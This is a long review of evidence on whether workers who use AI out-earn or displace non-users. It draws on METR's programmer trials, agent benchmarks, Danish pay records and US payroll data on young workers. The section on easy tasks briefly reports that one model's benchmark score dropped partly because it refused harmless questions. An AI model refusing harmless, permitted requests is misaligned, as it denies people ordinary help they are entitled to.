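Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a different kind of inequality, among people who use AI. They asked 179 students, most of them engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the exam afterwards. But the gain depended on how good students were at instructing AI and checking its answers, and those who were poor at this gained little or even did worse. Students' grades and prior knowledge did not predict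 who would benefit. Giving beginners a list of topics to study in a sensible order made their results more even.

If skill with AI matters this much, there is a useful skill to teach workers. But the evidence is limited, because the students rated their own skill with AI in a survey beforehand, and their ratings may partly reflect confidence. An exam also tests what people have learned, while employers mostly care about the work people produce.

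### Programmers who were slower with AI and thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distrusted earlier results for programmers because many trials had counted completed tasks or lines of code. A developer with AI can raise both counts by splitting one job into several or writing longer code. METR's own trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), fixed the tasks in advance. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code.

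The developers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

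The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the factors were specific to the study's expert developers and demanding projects. The researchers warned that AI might well help in other kinds of work, and that later models might speed up even these developers. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, so inexperience may have contributed, although most had used chatbots for many hours.

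The trial is one clear case where non-users would have had an advantage. It also shows why people's own accounts of how AI affects their work are poor evidence. The developers could have stopped using the tools at any time, but they kept using them because they misjudged the effect.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

By late 2025, programmers had much better tools, especially AI agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The trial used the same random assignment as the first but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

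The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. If the estimates are right, the returning developers did 22% more work per hour with AI, and the new ones did 4% more.

METR does not take these estimates at face value, mainly because many developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to join because they did not want to do half their work that way. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer said he left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned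 to that condition. The developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were therefore underrepresented, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. The lower pay may also have driven some people away.

Agents also made working time hard to measure. A developer may start an agent on one job and do something unrelated while it runs, and it is unclear how much of that time to count towards the first job. Some developers said that the quality of their code differed with and without AI. If so, the trial was comparing the time taken to produce code of different quality.

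An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), is consistent with METR's explanation. It estimates that AI made the developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial time saving. If their predictions were that informative, including the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average speedup.

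In a 2023 trial, BCG's consultants worked without GPT-4 because they were assigned to. Two years later, experienced programmers were turning down paid work on their own projects if they might have to do it without AI. One compared this to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The refusals show that they preferred not to work without AI, though they may still have been able to. But if the most enthusiastic users refuse to be in a comparison group, trials of this kind will tend to understate how much AI helps them.

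Even in a perfect trial, the measured gain from AI would depend on what it is compared with. In a comment reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, one of METR's researchers pointed out that heavy users may get worse at programming without AI. Their measured gain would then grow even if the tools stayed the same.

### What counts as being more productive

People report much larger gains in surveys than experiments have measured. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers how AI had changed their output. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the same people gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

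The two measures differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she would never have built it, because it matters little to her project. Someone who takes on many such tasks becomes very fast at producing things of modest value, but value matters more than speed for keeping a job or a client.

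Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well have been unusually keen on AI. METR could check public work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

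A gain for one person can also mean more work for a colleague. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which monitors software teams. Individual developers were producing more, but the time spent reviewing their code and the numbers of bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster. A trial that times only the person writing the code would not measure most of these effects. If reviewers cannot keep up, a team whose members all write faster may deliver little more than before, and the manager would have no reason to prefer the heaviest AI users.

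### AI alone against experts

AI can now do some kinds of expert work without a person operating it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A leading expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring fields would need much longer. The researchers gave the problems, without hints, to AI agents that could search the web and run programs.

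The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The whole set cost $116, about $2.30 per problem. At $20 an hour, a low wage for a physicist, an eight-hour day of human work costs $160, almost 70 times the agent's cost per problem. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and two cheaper models whose weights anyone can download solved 27 and 21. Since each agent attempted the set only once, small differences between them may be due to chance.

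Most of these problems involved adapting a known method to a new case, the sort of exercise supervisors give new researchers. None was a major open question. Chandra and colleagues now consider such problems unsuitable as first projects, except as practice. A beginner who is good with AI has little advantage on them over one who avoids it, because the supervisor can get the answer from an agent for the price of a coffee.

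They do not think agents can replace physicists altogether. Someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, turn them into calculations and, when a problem proves too hard, find an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at this and tend to propose problems full of details that physicists find dull. They acknowledge that this is an impression rather than a measurement, and they do not predict how long it will remain true.

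AI alone has also beaten experts at work that depends on explanation. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reproduces a Reuters report on a Stanford study in which law professors from 14 schools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM all answered 40 typical questions from first-year students. In blind comparisons of pairs of answers, the professors chose the AI answer as more helpful to students 75% of the time. The answers were short, however, and short answers are only part of what a professor offers students.

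### AI alone on paid freelance projects

Agents get very different results on paid projects with messier requirements. The Remote Labor Index tests them on work that clients had commissioned from freelancers, such as animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators judge whether each agent's work is at least as good as what the paid professional delivered.

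When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Yanakiev (2026) found that this was still the top score on 7 September. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the figure probably understates what AI can do now. But the best agent tested fell short of the professional on roughly five projects out of six.

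AI's price advantage is also much smaller here than in physics. The average project was worth about $580, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950. The true figure is lower, because the testers set the budget so that most attempts would stay within it. Still, a client who relied on AI alone would pay for several failures for each success, and would also need a way to tell which projects were acceptable.

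The time a professional needed for a project did not predict whether AI would fail at it. Agents could finish some digital art and coding jobs in minutes when a person would have needed hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A freelancer therefore cannot assume that long, complicated commissions are safe.

AI could pass more of these tests and still be unable to do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests and concluded that their tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession. In these tests, the client has already worked out what is needed and collected the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

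### Easy tasks that AI sometimes gets wrong

An agent that solves nearly every physics problem can still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in sets of four versions with small differences, such as changed names or colours. They asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times in a row, 16 correct answers in all.

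The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. They got all 16 answers right in 86% of the sets on average, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 91% to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Small error rates add up when work has many steps. If a model were right 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete 16 steps without an error only 72% of the time. The best models do better than that because some of their mistakes are predictable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A professional can learn not to use AI for tasks it always gets wrong, but she has to check every answer to catch the mistakes it makes only sometimes.

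These results exaggerate how often AI fails at simple things, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They also dropped questions that too many people failed. Even so, individual people answered only 91% of the remaining original questions correctly. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### When the human partner adds value

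In the full pool of questions from which Kelly and colleagues chose, people did worst on mathematics and logic and best on images, while the models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. People who work with AI are most useful when they are good at what it is bad at, so looking over an AI-drafted floor plan can add more than rechecking its arithmetic.

How often AI is right also affects whether checking improves the result. Suppose AI alone is right in a share a of cases. A professional corrects a share c of its wrong answers but also overrules a share f of its right ones. Together they are right in a share a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c of cases. This is better than AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, meaning that the professional corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

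If AI is right 60% of the time and a worker corrects half of its mistakes, she improves the results as long as she overrules fewer than one in three of its right answers. If AI is right 98% of the time and she still corrects half of its mistakes, she has to overrule fewer than one in 98, because a more accurate AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly overrule.

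The physics trial shows how easily this can happen. GPT-6 Astra made only one real mistake in 50 answers. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong, but then found that those answers were correct and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. An expert who had replaced the model's answers with her own would therefore have made the results worse. Comparing the two and investigating the differences worked better because it exposed the human errors, but it added expert time to an answer that had cost $2.30.

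On freelance projects, checking is much more valuable, and it requires professional skill. For one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude, as anyone who opened the 3D file could see. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for such checks, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For now, clients who cannot judge the work themselves need a skilled person to check it.

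The effect of AI also depends on the kind of task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that AI tends to help people more with producing ideas and content than with judgements and decisions. Their own trial fits this pattern, since AI improved the shoe plans but misled consultants about the brands. Both studies predate today's models, which are much better at reasoning, so the difference may have narrowed. But even these models need the relevant information. The consultants who got the brand case right noticed that the interviews contradicted the impression given by the spreadsheet. In real companies, such information is often not recorded, so AI cannot use it unless someone provides it.

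Hardly any of these studies measured how much better a skilled person with current AI does than current AI alone. The trials with consultants, lawyers and programmers had no group in which AI worked alone, and the tests of agents had no group in which a professional helped. Yanakiev cites a finding by Upwork that pairing an agent with a human expert raised completion rates by up to 70%, but Upwork is a marketplace that earns money from human freelancers, and "up to" describes the best case rather than the average. Still, whether the AI user in the saying keeps her job once her employer has the same AI depends on how much she improves on what it does alone.

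### From better work to lost jobs

In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), Daniel Schwarcz, who led the trial of newer legal tools, concludes from it that cautious law firms may soon be at a disadvantage, because early adopters will set standards of speed and quality that others have to match. This is close to the saying, but it is about firms rather than individual workers.

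Gains of 50% to 130% make his argument plausible, but the trial could not test it because no student won or lost a client. A cautious firm would lose business only if clients noticed the better work or were offered a lower price, were willing to change lawyers, and did so before the firm adopted AI. In the same article, Schwarcz writes that AI had made only a modest difference to daily legal practice by early 2026.

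The trials also provide little evidence about people who choose not to use AI, because they assign people to work without it at random. Their non-users include many who would gladly have used it. METR's second trial suggests that the people with the most to gain from AI are the first to refuse to work without it. If so, those who still don't use AI may be in jobs where it helps less, like the barrister who already has plenty of drafts, and the average gain in a trial would overstate how far behind they are.

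The trials are also too short to show what employers do with the extra output. BCG rewarded its consultants for quality, not for finishing early. Another employer might use the same gain to take on more clients, or to do the same work after cutting some consultants, including some who use AI. In the translators' example, the non-user loses income because the market price of her work falls, and a trial with a few hundred participants is too small to lower that price.

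## Tax and survey records that compare users with non-users

Records of pay and employment can show how people who took up AI fared over the following years compared with colleagues who did not, which the trials leave out. The simplest comparisons seem to confirm the claim that workers who use AI displace those who do not. In a 2025 global PwC survey described in *New Research Shows Daily AI Users Earn More and Advance Faster* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025), 92% of daily users said AI had made them more productive, against 58% of infrequent users. Daily users also reported better job security and pay growth. Alessi (2026) writes in *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity* that the top 15% of British AI users report stronger performance reviews and pay increases.

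Alessi runs Google in the UK and Ireland, and PwC advises companies on AI, so both have reasons to publicise such results. But the main weakness is selection bias, because users and non-users already differed before either group had heard of ChatGPT.

### Who uses AI at work

Use of AI at work rises steeply with income and education. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which 15.9% of workers earning under $50,000 had used AI in their job in the past year, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026) reports that Americans with a graduate degree were more than four times as likely as high-school graduates to have used generative AI at work in the previous month.

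Users also tend to be young and male. Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in mid-2025 (*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*). Among people with similar education, income and occupations, those in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use AI than those in their fifties, and men were 7 points more likely than women. More motivated workers also used it more. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) found that women in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found a gap between men and women across 35 European countries, mostly in the occupations where AI is most useful.

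Employers tend to pay educated and motivated people more whether or not they use AI. Young people earn less on average, but their pay usually grows faster. Because AI users tend to be younger, they will look better off in a survey that asks about recent pay rises. Many non-users did not choose to avoid AI. In the New York Fed's survey, 37% of employees said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited the tools.

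A pay gap existed even before ChatGPT. Büchel and Pourkhataei Monsef, of the German Economic Institute, found that German employees who worked with earlier kinds of AI in 2020 earned about 4% more per hour than otherwise similar employees. The gap was the same however intensively they used AI. If AI itself had raised their pay, heavy users should have gained more than light users.

### Comparing changes in pay

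Difference-in-differences avoids much of this problem by comparing how the pay of two groups changed, instead of how much each group earns. For example, researchers could ask accountants in late 2024 whether they use AI, then look up what the same people earned in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| | Monthly pay, November 2022 | Monthly pay, December 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $5,500 | $6,050 | 10% |
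| Non-users | $5,000 | $5,500 | 10% |
| Users' lead | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

A survey in December 2024 would find that users earn 10% more than non-users, the same gap as before they had ChatGPT. The difference-in-differences estimate is the growth in users' pay minus the growth in non-users' pay. Here both grew at the same rate, so the estimate is zero. If users' pay had risen by 15%, to $6,325, the estimate would be five percentage points.

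The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups, such as a better degree, and changes that affect both equally, such as inflation. It does not remove differences in pay growth that have nothing to do with AI, so researchers have to assume that, without AI, pay in both groups would have grown at the same rate. They can't prove this, but they can check whether it grew at the same rate before ChatGPT was released.

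### Two years of Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, applied this method to 11 occupations in Denmark: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, lawyers, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to complete a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces did so. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to Danish tax records of monthly earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

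About 60% of respondents had used an AI chatbot for work. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than non-users of the same occupation, age, sex and experience whose employers did not encourage it. Users without such encouragement earned about 4% more than the same group of non-users. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT was released.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users after ChatGPT's release and estimated effects close to zero on earnings, hours and hourly wages. The confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The earnings estimate allows for the slightly faster growth in users' earnings before ChatGPT. The researchers also found no effect on the pay of daily users, of people who had started by 2023, or of people who said AI saved them more than an hour on days when they used it. No single occupation showed a significant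 effect, though the occupation-level estimates are much less precise.

Non-users at workplaces that encouraged AI, where more of their colleagues used it, fared about as well as non-users elsewhere. 99.5% of non-users and 97.7% of users said that AI chatbots had not affected their earnings.

This is strong evidence against the saying for Danish employees up to the end of 2024. But the survey sampled only people who were working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it would have missed anyone who lost a job in 2023 for lack of AI skills and left the occupation.

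### Users who changed occupation

Users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, users' working time in their current occupation had risen by 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. This is roughly equivalent to four more users than non-users in every 100 moving into a new full-time occupation since ChatGPT came out. The pattern was clearest in IT support and weaker among office clerks. It did not appear in teaching or accounting, which require years of formal education.

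This fits Autor's idea that AI can help people do expert work for which they have less training. But newcomers may also use chatbots because they have a lot to look up. Humlum and Vestergaard consider both explanations. Users had not begun to change jobs more often than non-users before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that they were people who had always changed jobs more often.

The earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of everyone in Denmark who had a job at both dates. The comparison group was not limited to non-users who also changed occupation. People often change occupation because the new one pays better, so some of the faster growth would probably have happened without AI.

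If AI did help these people move, they may have taken better jobs that non-users would otherwise have filled, which would be a limited form of what the saying describes. Non-users who missed out would have kept their old salaries, so the loss would hardly show in non-users' average pay.

### Workplaces that encouraged AI

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces. About 43% of the workers surveyed had an employer that explicitly encouraged AI chatbots, while 6% had one that banned them. Staff numbers at workplaces that encouraged AI did not change relative to the others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. Hiring and departure rates did not change either, even where employers also bought a company chatbot and trained people to use it.

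The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in several exposed Danish occupations, as a payroll study has also found in the United States. But their share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. The largest drop consistent with the estimates is a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Since they account for 43% of the total, that would lower the overall share by about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points. Employers could still have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work later. The comparison would miss this if it was equally common among employers that encouraged AI and those that did not.

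The workplace records partly fill the gap left by the survey sample, because they cover everyone who worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including people who later left. These people did not lose hours at workplaces that encouraged AI, and they were no more likely to leave their occupations. However, the records do not identify who used AI. If users gained hours at the expense of non-users in the same office, the two changes would cancel out.

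### Why faster work may not raise pay

An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%. The later version rules out pay gains above 2%, so it would have detected a gain equal to the full time saving but might have missed one equal to half of it. According to The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages*, the earlier version estimated that only 3% to 7% of the time savings showed up in wages. At that rate, a worker who saved 3% of her time would earn only 0.1% to 0.2% more.

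Even people who reported saving an hour a day, or 12.5% of an eight-hour day, did not earn more, so small average savings cannot explain the results for heavy users. These people may have overestimated how much time they saved, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Saved time also has to produce something the employer values. In Denmark, 85% of users said they spent at least some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. But some of the other tasks existed only because of AI, and such work offsets part of the gain even if it is necessary. Reviewing AI output and making sure its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks people described. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly dealing with students who used it.

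Unlike the Danish researchers, Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the time they saved as leisure on the job. Koreans who had used AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but those who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between the two was 0.008, which means there was almost no relationship. The Danish researchers asked people directly what they did with the time, which may partly explain the disagreement, since employees may be reluctant to tell a survey that they are relaxing at work.

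Even when output rises, the employer may keep the extra income. An employer that supplies the chatbot and the training has little reason to raise wages if it could teach a replacement the same skills. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that many German employees use AI that their employers never introduced. A manager who does not know about the tool will not reward its use, and an employee who cites it when asking for a pay rise may get more work instead.

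Wage-setting rules only partly explain why saving time with AI did not raise workers' pay. Danish teachers' pay depends on collective agreements, so a teacher who works faster can't expect a rise. But software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually and reported larger time savings, and their pay did not increase either. Some users may also accept the same pay because AI makes their work more pleasant.

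### Results from other countries

Unlike the Danish study, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Employee Pay in the United Kingdom* (Schulz, Valizade and colleagues, 2025) found that people who worked with AI more often had higher pay. The link was strongest for lower-skilled workers, particularly where employees had a say in pay decisions. If AI caused the higher pay, the result would support Baldwin's view that average workers have the most to gain.

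The design is weaker, however. The researchers surveyed employees only once, in May and June 2023, so they could not check what the same people had earned before they used AI. In Denmark, a comparison at a single date would have shown users earning up to 9% more, though ChatGPT caused none of that difference. The researchers' measure of AI also included robots and other automated equipment. They had no data on each person's employer, so they used averages for firms of similar size in the same industry and region.

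European data on firms are also more favourable. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. Workers at the adopting firms earn more, but these firms may have paid better already. Even if a firm shares its gains, it might raise everyone's pay, so its AI users would gain nothing relative to their colleagues.

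American surveys have asked users and non-users how they expect AI to affect their jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that workers who use AI put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who do not. Within the same broad occupational group, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the expected chance of job loss. In the Federal Reserve survey reported by Axios, however, users were more likely to expect AI to help their careers than to worry that it would replace them. These findings are compatible, because people can believe both that AI will probably help them and that they run a real risk of losing their job.

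### What the Danish results cannot rule out

A comparison of users with non-users in the same occupation would show no difference if AI lowered pay equally for everyone in it. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reports an occupation-wide decline of this kind in the United States, where wages in highly exposed jobs fell by 4.9% relative to jobs with little exposure. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for a similar decline in Denmark and found none. The combined share of all hours and earnings in the 11 occupations they studied stayed at 20% after ChatGPT's release.

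The finding that workplaces did not cut jobs also does not rule out small cuts. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that when people use AI for only a small part of their work, job cuts would be hard to see in employment data even if employers converted all the saved time into them. A rough calculation shows that this applies to Denmark. About 76% of workers had used AI where the employer encouraged it, against 41% where the employer did nothing. If users save 3% of their time, the extra users save about 1% of the workplace's hours. Converting all of those hours into job cuts would reduce staff by about 1%, which is within the 2% that the study cannot exclude.

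Use was still light when the records ended. Only 7% of Danish workers used chatbots daily where employers took no initiative, compared with 28% where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training. In Germany, *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026) found that 64% of nearly 10,000 employees used AI but only 20% used it frequently. The median American user in the survey by Hartley and colleagues spent five hours a week using AI.

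The tools have also changed a great deal since December 2024, when the Danish users had chatbots rather than today's agents. Most employees in the study negotiate pay once a year, so the records cover about two rounds of negotiation, both before such agents were available.

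## Employment records by occupation and by firm

Payroll records from the United States run to June 2026, a year and a half past the end of the Danish records, and cover millions of people. They do not show who uses AI, so researchers compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, or firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. These comparisons can reveal job losses that affect both users and non-users, but not whether users gain at the expense of non-users.

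### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into fifths.

The records show no general loss of jobs. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

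Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

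Older workers in the same occupations had no such shortfall. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is high.

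### Occupations where AI does the task itself

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish automating use, in which AI does a task in the worker's place, from complementary use, in which it helps the worker do it. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by 2.4 percentage points more where complementary use was one standard deviation higher.

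Once the researchers accounted for the kind of use, the amount of use made no clear difference to young workers' employment. This weakens the case for advising workers to use AI as much as possible, because what they use it for seems to matter more. But the data sort requests by task and do not identify the occupation of the person asking. Some of the requests that automate programming with Claude may come from people who would otherwise have paid a programmer, much as managers took over typists' work.

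The researchers suspect that AI is best at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, gained through practice. Consistent with this, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the slower growth among young people is no longer statistically clear after adjusting for education, so the evidence for this explanation is thin.

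### How much of the shortfall is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early signs and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. One rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the shortfall, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly, so overhiring by these companies cannot be the main reason.

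Other explanations are harder to test. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment gap, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
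| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Only adjusting for education changes the estimate much, lowering it from about 18 points to about 9. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35%. If young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower estimate is better. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. A shortfall also appears in exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which trouble among graduates cannot explain. In these occupations, it extends to workers up to the age of 30.

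Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. But a similar fall can happen without AI. Meng and Chen report that the relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

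National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the confidence interval included zero. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many knowledge workers, the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll records. The shortfall may therefore be real in these industries, but the payroll figure may be much too large for the whole economy.

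Government employment records are consistent with this. Meng and Chen cite a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, who found a relative decline of 12.4% in employment among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries up to mid-2025 and attributed as much as a quarter of it to monetary policy. In the payroll data, the relative decline in employment among the most exposed young workers was largest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm, employment of young people in exposed occupations still tended to lag, but the size of the estimate depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

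### Firms that advertised for people to install AI

If AI is causing the fall in hiring, the fall should be larger at firms that have adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with LinkedIn CVs and job advertisements covering more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

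From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, after a year and a half. Senior employment at adopters kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales.

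They then aligned firms by the date of the first such advertisement. Adopters and non-adopters showed no significant difference in the two years before that date. About six months after it, junior employment at adopters began to fall, and after two years it was 8% lower. As in the payroll study, the main cause was less hiring. Juniors at adopters became slightly less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do disappeared from adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not from those for senior ones.

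The timing raises a doubt about AI's role, because junior employment started falling within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less of a junior's work than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, but they could not test this directly. If managers expected too much of AI, some of the lost jobs may return.

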